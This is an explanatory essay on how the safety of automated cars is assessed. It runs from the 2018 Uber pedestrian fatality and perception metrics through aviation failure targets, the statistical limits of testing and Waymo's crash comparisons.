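The best-documented fatal perception failure in an automated car involved very few missed detections. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, and no sensor reported a fault.

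| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
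| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lane. So although the system had several seconds of data showing something moving across the road, it never predicted that the pedestrian would cross.

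The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so the car began to slow gradually and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was traveling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, just before it hit the pedestrian.

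If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognized the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph, assuming the brakes worked instantly. If the software had recognized the emergency 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 meters away, the car could have stopped in time by braking at 2.7 m/s². Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

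Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

A per-frame recall score that ignored class labels could have counted much of this encounter as a success. Validating each sensor separately might not have revealed the problem either, because the fault was in how the software processed the combined data.

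### Needless braking

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, but its remedy was dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind, and frequent false alarms make a car unusable. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports 12.3 false alarms an hour for a road-work detector used on its own, or about one every five minutes.

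As with misses, the number of false detections matters less than how long they last and where they are. Kaul and colleagues score each false object by the speed a car would lose by braking for it, and each missed object by the hardest braking it would demand at any moment. In one recording, a false object stayed about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds, enough to cost the car 26 km/h. In another, a system with both lidar and cameras missed a real car in its own lane for about 16 seconds. The totals for cars in a standard set of driving recordings were:

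| System | Missed cars | Misses demanding hard braking | False cars | Total speed lost to false cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint reported 11% more false cars than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less needless braking, because its false cars were less persistent. BEVFusion nearly eliminated needless braking but had the most misses rated as dangerous. Part of the difference may come from using the same confidence threshold for all three systems. The counts of dangerous misses are also far too high because the method doesn't account for where the lanes are. About 90% of those misses were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, not to certify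 safety.

### Scoring the decision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already proposed judging a sensing system by whether its errors change what the car does. Misplacing a stopped car 150 meters ahead by 5 meters is an error of only about 3% of the distance, but it can make the stopped car appear to be in the wrong lane and so change whether the automated car brakes.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, score whole braking episodes. An episode is an unbroken run of frames in which the car should be braking, and it counts as missed only if the system never brakes during it. Their system scans each frame at low resolution, then tests where an unseen object would change the braking decision. It rescans only those places and the detections behind the current decision at higher resolution.

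On three sets of recordings, the system made the same decision in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames as a detector that used the whole frame at the higher resolution. Both missed about a third of the braking episodes, on average. Most frames require no braking, so agreement across all frames is a poor measure of performance on the ones that do. The low-resolution scan alone missed fewer episodes, 27%, but only because it braked so often; 76% of its braking was needless. With the full method, that share fell to 36%. The detector was general-purpose and used a single front camera, so these are not the rates of a commercial robotaxi.

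Pham Cong and colleagues also let the systems control the brakes in a simulator, on 155 routes with three runs each. Their method missed 0.28 braking episodes per run, compared with 0.33 for the whole-frame detector, and braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with their method and 1.1% with the detector. That is about two runs and five, too few to show whether the systems differ.

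Better detection scores don't always mean fewer collisions. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the simulated collision rate, ignoring the sign. A score that also penalized placing objects too far away, or failing to cover the side facing the car, had a correlation of 0.93. When they retrained a driving model to put more weight on the near side of objects, its standard detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but so did its collision rate, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

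Many collisions would still happen even with perfect detection. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorted automated planners' collisions by whether the planner had detected the object it hit. The planners had detected the object in 71% to 85% of collisions and had not detected it in 11% to 21%.

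## The aviation failure target and the limits of testing

The sensing target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for cars, less than one dangerous mistake per billion hours, is also the limit that aviation regulators set for the worst failures of an airliner's systems. The current US guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a maximum rate:

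| Class | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

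Each step up in severity lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100. The limits therefore allow the same expected harm from each class of failure only if each class is about 100 times as bad as the class below it.

The billion-hour figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

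The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and an aircraft may have many kinds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Such a fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in that time. If each aircraft had 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would lose about ten aircraft. The FAA says the figure isn't an accident-rate goal, and has kept it because service experience with it has been acceptable.

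Besides meeting the numerical target, the manufacturer must ensure that no single failure can be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### Dividing the target among parts

Nobody tests an aircraft for a billion hours. Engineers instead draw a fault tree, which starts from one catastrophic event and works down to the part failures that could cause it. They then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of part failures that are enough to cause the event. If the parts fail independently and rarely, then:

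**P(event) ≈ Σ over cut sets (product of the failure probabilities of the parts in the set)**

Suppose an event has ten cut sets, each consisting of two parts. Splitting the failure target equally gives each cut set a probability of 1 in 10 billion per hour. Two independent parts meet that limit if each fails once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate for one part takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 1,000 hours on each of 300 copies. The fault tree therefore allows 20 practical tests, one for each part, in place of an impossible test of the event's overall rate.

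The calculation also has to include failures that nobody notices. In one of the FAA's examples, the working part has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. Its backup fails four times in a million hours, but 1,000 hours can pass before anyone finds out, so the chance that it has already failed is 0.4%. Both parts fail, causing a catastrophe, on one flight in a billion. The example has seven cut sets, or sets of failures that are enough to cause a catastrophe, and they add up to about 0.9 catastrophes per billion flight hours, which meets the target.

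The design still breaks the FAA's rules. They allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has failed unnoticed, and here the chance is 4 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would fix this. Another part in the example fails once in 50,000 hours, which is too often for a part whose failure would be catastrophic if a different backup had already failed. These rules limit how long an aircraft can fly one failure away from disaster, which the total doesn't measure.

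Fault trees work well for parts that break or wear out. But a design mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and an analyst who derives the tree from the design may overlook the same thing the designer did. Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults.

### Why testing can't show such rates for software

Running one machine for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no method of testing could avoid such a wait.

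Butler and Finelli first convert the target into a failure probability per run. Flight-control software reads its inputs and calculates a response at least ten times a second, so a ten-hour flight involves at least 360,000 runs. To keep the chance of failure during the flight to one in a billion, the failure probability per run can be at most about 2.8 in 10^15. Because the flight lasts ten hours, this target is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. Even the looser target requires three billion hours without a failure under the rule of three, which would take 10,000 machines 34 years. Butler and Finelli think developers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

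Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and that the last fault alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. After 40 failures in a command and control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

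A developer could instead have three teams write the program separately and let the majority decide, much as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for sensing. This again depends on the versions failing independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

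For very reliable programs, joint failures are also too rare to measure. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently. Even so, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure:

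**P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. By the same rule, it must have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running a billion more.

These arguments don't show that software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Statistics from many copies in use can demonstrate such reliability, but only after people have come to depend on the system.

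Aviation mostly does without numerical estimates of software reliability. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigor where a failure would be worse. Aviation's software guidance, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, leaves out methods for predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

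### Systems that act rarely and systems that act all the time

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that seldom act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours takes 1.1 million years for a program that runs ten times a second, but only 16 days for one that runs once a month. The second program needs fewer tests because it has fewer occasions to fail in the same period.

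IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar distinction. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the standard's three modes of operation. A low-demand function acts only when needed, at most once a year, like the emergency shutdown of a reactor. A high-demand function also acts only when needed, but more than once a year. A continuous function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

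Low-demand functions have a limit on failures per demand, and the other two have a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with bands that PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial electronics, lists on a poster. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, work out how much failure-free use would show with 95% confidence that software is below the upper limit of each band:

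| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 30 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 300 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 3,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 30,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 300 million |

The per-demand and per-hour scales match for a function that gets one demand a year. A year has about 10,000 hours, so if the function fails on one demand in 1,000, it fails about once in 10 million hours. Each figure is the upper limit for SIL 3 on its scale.

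A robot gets far more demands than that. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop for a person 20 times an hour and fails to stop one time in 1,000. It then fails once every 50 hours, which is 2,000 times too often even for SIL 1, although the per-demand scale would put it at the edge of SIL 3. To reach the upper limit of SIL 2, it could fail only once in 20 million stops.

Stopping for people is a high-demand function. A humanoid's balance control is a continuous one, because the robot falls if the control stops working. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reproduces the IEC's examples of continuous functions, which include speed control in machinery and the electronic control of an aircraft's wing and tail surfaces. For both kinds of function, the limit for a robot is a rate per hour.

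Ladkin and Littlewood warn that comparing a log of failure-free hours with the table is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones and someone detected every failure. In one of their examples, a rare combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, where it stops performing its safety function. This case is missing from the supplier's failure-free record because maintenance doesn't count as normal use, but a customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures.

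The standard doesn't require this evidence for software. It recommends development methods instead, as aviation does. Ladkin and Littlewood, however, think a statistical demonstration should be routine.

### 275 million miles without a death

Cars have a less demanding target per hour than airliners, but testing still takes too long. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the answer directly:

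**3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death**

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A car that is safer than a human driver could still easily fail the test. A car as safe as a human driver would pass only 5% of the time, one twice as safe 22%, and one ten times as safe 74%.

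Kalra and Paddock find that some comparisons would require driving hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that test driving can't show that the cars are safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale. Less severe crashes are more common and give results sooner, which is why Waymo's mileage is informative.

Strigini still defended the calculation in December 2025, in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He said the conclusion is right if the distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. Developers have tried to get around the limit by adding other evidence, making rare events more common in tests, and combining both in a structured argument.

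### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one, such as 80% confidence that the death rate is below some engineering goal. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

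*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* and other work apply the method to cars, and a simple version shows how it behaves. Let θ be the prior confidence that the death rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the rate the developer wants to rule out. The least favorable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above p, where a car is too dangerous but only slightly, so that clean miles reveal the least. After n miles without a death:

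**confidence that the rate is at most p = θ × e^(−εn) / (θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn))**

If p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times as safe as a human | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

So the method helps most when the assessor is already nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible level. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that limited prior knowledge can also support useful claims, and proposes getting that knowledge from design and verification.

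The main question is whether anyone can justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n products all met the target. Starting from ignorance, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. Few developers of automated cars could claim such a run, because each earlier product must resemble the new one and have a long enough record to count as a success.

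*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) later relaxed the method's assumption that test results are independent. It added a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous one did.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that record failures but not their type. A safety monitor can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, and a log that records only "four failures in 50,000 decisions" doesn't show how many were missed hazards. They find that attempts to use such logs cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. Even a detailed log can't show whether the car would have crashed if the monitor hadn't braked, so analysts have to reconstruct that from a simulation.

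### Making rare failures common

Simulated miles are easy to generate, but ordinary simulation spends most of them on situations where a crash is very unlikely. Suppose another vehicle cuts in very close in one encounter in 100,000, and the car crashes in one in ten of those cut-ins and never otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million per encounter, so observing 100 crashes takes about 100 million simulated encounters.

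Importance sampling makes the dangerous event frequent and then corrects for having done so:

**estimated crash probability = (1 / n) × Σ over crashes (real frequency of the scenario / frequency in the simulation)**

If half of the simulated encounters have a close cut-in, 2,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, which is again one in a million, but with 50,000 times fewer runs.

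In practice, nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Nature*, used dense reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for safety validation. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the technique to generate test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this line of work as evidence that learning programs can find failures. But crashes are so rare that a program rewarded only for crashes gets little feedback. The 2026 framework therefore adds a risk field, which scores how dangerous a situation is even when no crash follows.

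The search can also miss a whole class of failures, which makes the estimate too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) reduces this risk by calculating an upper bound instead of a direct estimate. A neural network learns a region of situations meant to enclose all the failures, and the method estimates the probability of the whole region.

Every version depends on the simulator's accuracy. In the cut-in example, the one-in-100,000 frequency has to come from real traffic, and the one-in-ten chance of a crash has to match how the real car senses and brakes. If close cut-ins are really three times as common, so are the crashes they cause, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. A failure that the simulator can't produce, such as glare confusing a camera that the simulator models as perfect, gets an estimated probability of zero.

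The method therefore replaces some test driving with work to validate the simulator. This is often worthwhile because engineers can measure traffic and braking without waiting for deaths. But to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles, they still need evidence that the simulator is accurate in very unusual situations, where real data are scarce.

### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

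A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as that a car is safe enough to operate in one city, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. Simulations might support the claim that the car can handle other vehicles cutting in, and test drives might support the claim that the simulator is realistic.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is the best-known framework of this kind for automated vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinizing the evidence behind safety claims. They discuss it alongside three narrower standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning components, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components.

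An approach called Assurance 2.0 adds an explicit search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. For example, a claim about the whole year would have a defeater if all the test drives took place in dry weather.

A safety case makes gaps in the evidence visible, but it can't fill them. Littlewood and Strigini complain that developers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They show that even formally combining a good development record with a long test without failures raises confidence only modestly. If the part of the safety case about deaths relies on a few million miles of driving, the rest of the argument has to justify a great deal of confidence by other means.

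Deploying vehicles in stages reduces the risk from the missing evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release vehicles gradually and use each stage's record to predict how long the next can run without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula roughly illustrates this. After 10 million failure-free miles, the chance of another million without a failure is 10/11, or about 91%, but the chance of another 10 million is only 50%. A developer who wants about a 91% chance of a failure-free stage could therefore increase the total mileage by 10% at each stage. The public still bears some risk, but the evidence from earlier stages limits the size of each new one.

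### What a software update does to the record

All this evidence applies only to the software version that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, but automated cars get updates far too often for one version to complete 275 million miles of testing.

An update that is almost certainly harmless can still add significant risk. Suppose it has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that kills someone once per million miles. On average, that adds one death per 100 million miles, which is about the total death rate for human drivers. The added risk is the same whether the old version drove a million clean miles or a billion.

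Driving after an update can rule out serious new faults fairly quickly, but subtler ones take much longer. If the new version has a 1% chance of a fault that kills once in a million miles, three million miles without a fatal crash would cut that chance to about 0.05%. A fault that kills once in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles to rule out equally well.

Discarding all of the old record would also be wasteful if most of the system hasn't changed. For a modified aircraft, the FAA asks the manufacturer to assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result can be as brief as a statement that the old assessment still applies, or as extensive as a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe.

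*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence an old record provides when conditions change. In its example, a car with a clean record in winter starts driving in summer, when dangerous situations are less common. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The target is less than one failure in 1,000 scenarios, and the assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

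With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises the final confidence from 84% to about 90%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. More winter driving would add little, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

In the example, only the season changes, not the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend the method to software updates, for which a figure like that 90% would be harder to defend. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the new version for a long time without a failure.

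## What Waymo's driverless miles show about measured harm

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and it is enough driving for analysts to count injuries directly instead of estimating them from a failure probability.

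Waymo publishes rates and differences, from which we can calculate the totals. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,024 injury crashes (841 / 0.8212), and Waymo's cars had 183.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
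|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Three crashes is a small number to base a rate on. The exact 95% Poisson interval runs from an average of 0.62 crashes, at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, to an average of 8.77, at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Waymo's true rate of serious crashes could therefore be from one per 440 million miles to one per 31 million. Even the highest rate in that range is 85% below the human rate.

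The count also depends on police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the report describes someone as killed or incapacitated, and it classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. At least five crashes in the period could have qualified. Two driverless crashes before 2025 appear in federal data as serious, and two crashes in 2025 were fatal. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of the fifth, a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, that seriously injured the driver of an SUV. If all five counted, the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%.

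At least three more candidate crashes have occurred in the same five areas since June. In Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, swerved and then hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record reports that a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo. Its *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a similar crash in Phoenix in November. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, so these crashes happened over roughly 90 million miles. Adding them to the original three would double the count but leave the rate about 92% below the human benchmark.

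### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It limits the data to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use and excludes freeways, where it has too few miles for a comparison.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and run into each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's crash rate is based only on Waymo's own miles, even when the other car has a human driver, so the matching human rate is one in 100. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would nearly halve the human rate.

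The benchmark also reflects where in a city the cars drive. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the miles its cars drive there, so the benchmark is higher if they drive mostly in dense districts, where people crash more often.

Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, an estimated 32% nationally. It divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

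Together, these choices produce very different benchmarks for different cities:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

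Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction relative to the benchmark is larger in San Francisco because the benchmark there is more than three times as high.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Front-to-rear collisions made up 88 of its 183 injury crashes, and its reduction for this type is only 48%. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the car's own behavior matters more, it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404.

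Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12 more. Where a Waymo may have made a mistake, it was nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place. Counting only crashes that were legally Waymo's fault could miss harm from such mistakes.

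### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. These include many incidents that no human driver would report, such as one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

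Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with no usable description. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

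They judged that 159 crashes were reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's cars had driven 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so they had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on which incidents count as crashes:

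| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row isn't a fair comparison because it sets Waymo crashes that include minor scratches against other drivers' police-reported crashes. Dividing the federal crash total by Waymo's mileage gives a similar number. The researchers' coding of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but it seems to be biased against Waymo. It includes all the doubtful cases, and only 68% of the crashes they called clearly reportable had any recorded police involvement.

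In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 35%, while Waymo reports 90%. Most of the gap arises because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, while the 90% covers only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%. For crashes without injuries, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, at 1.25 against 1.13. Injury crashes make up over half of the crashes police record in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco-area police probably record relatively few minor crashes.

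The remaining difference, between 76% and 90%, comes mainly from the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Correcting for those would raise their baseline from 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the gap between 1.9 and Waymo's baseline of 6.71 presumably comes from giving more weight to the dense streets where Waymo drives. Against a baseline of 1.9, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about 64% lower. The size of the reduction in San Francisco is therefore much less certain than the fact that there is one.

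Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, by 3%, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The Poisson interval for two crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, enough to show a clear reduction in injury crashes.

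### From crashes back to decisions

Waymo's cars have one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, that is 100,000 hours of driving. If the software makes ten decisions a second, the pace that Butler and Finelli assumed for flight control, the rate per decision is:

**1,500,000 miles / 15 mph × 3,600 seconds × 10 decisions = one injury crash per 3.6 billion decisions**

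As a success rate, this is 99.99999997%. If human drivers also made ten decisions a second, they would have one injury crash per 640 million decisions, a success rate of 99.9999998%. The two rates look almost identical, but the human rate means more than five times as many injury crashes.

Nobody could have predicted this from a benchmark that scores individual decisions. If the software makes one wrong decision in 1,000, it makes 3.6 million wrong decisions for each injury crash. If it makes one in a million, it makes 3,600. Either error rate can produce the same crash rate, depending on factors the benchmark doesn't measure: how many errors the software corrects a tenth of a second later, how many happen on an empty street, and how many another driver compensates for.

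Errors also persist from one decision to the next. For example, a detector never finds some pedestrians. Multiplying per-decision error rates would therefore greatly underestimate the crash rate.

Other people also cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 reportable crashes, and possibly in five more. If the same share applied to injury crashes, Waymo would be the main contributor to one injury crash per 23 billion decisions. The remaining crashes depend on how often other drivers fail to stop, which Waymo's software does not control.

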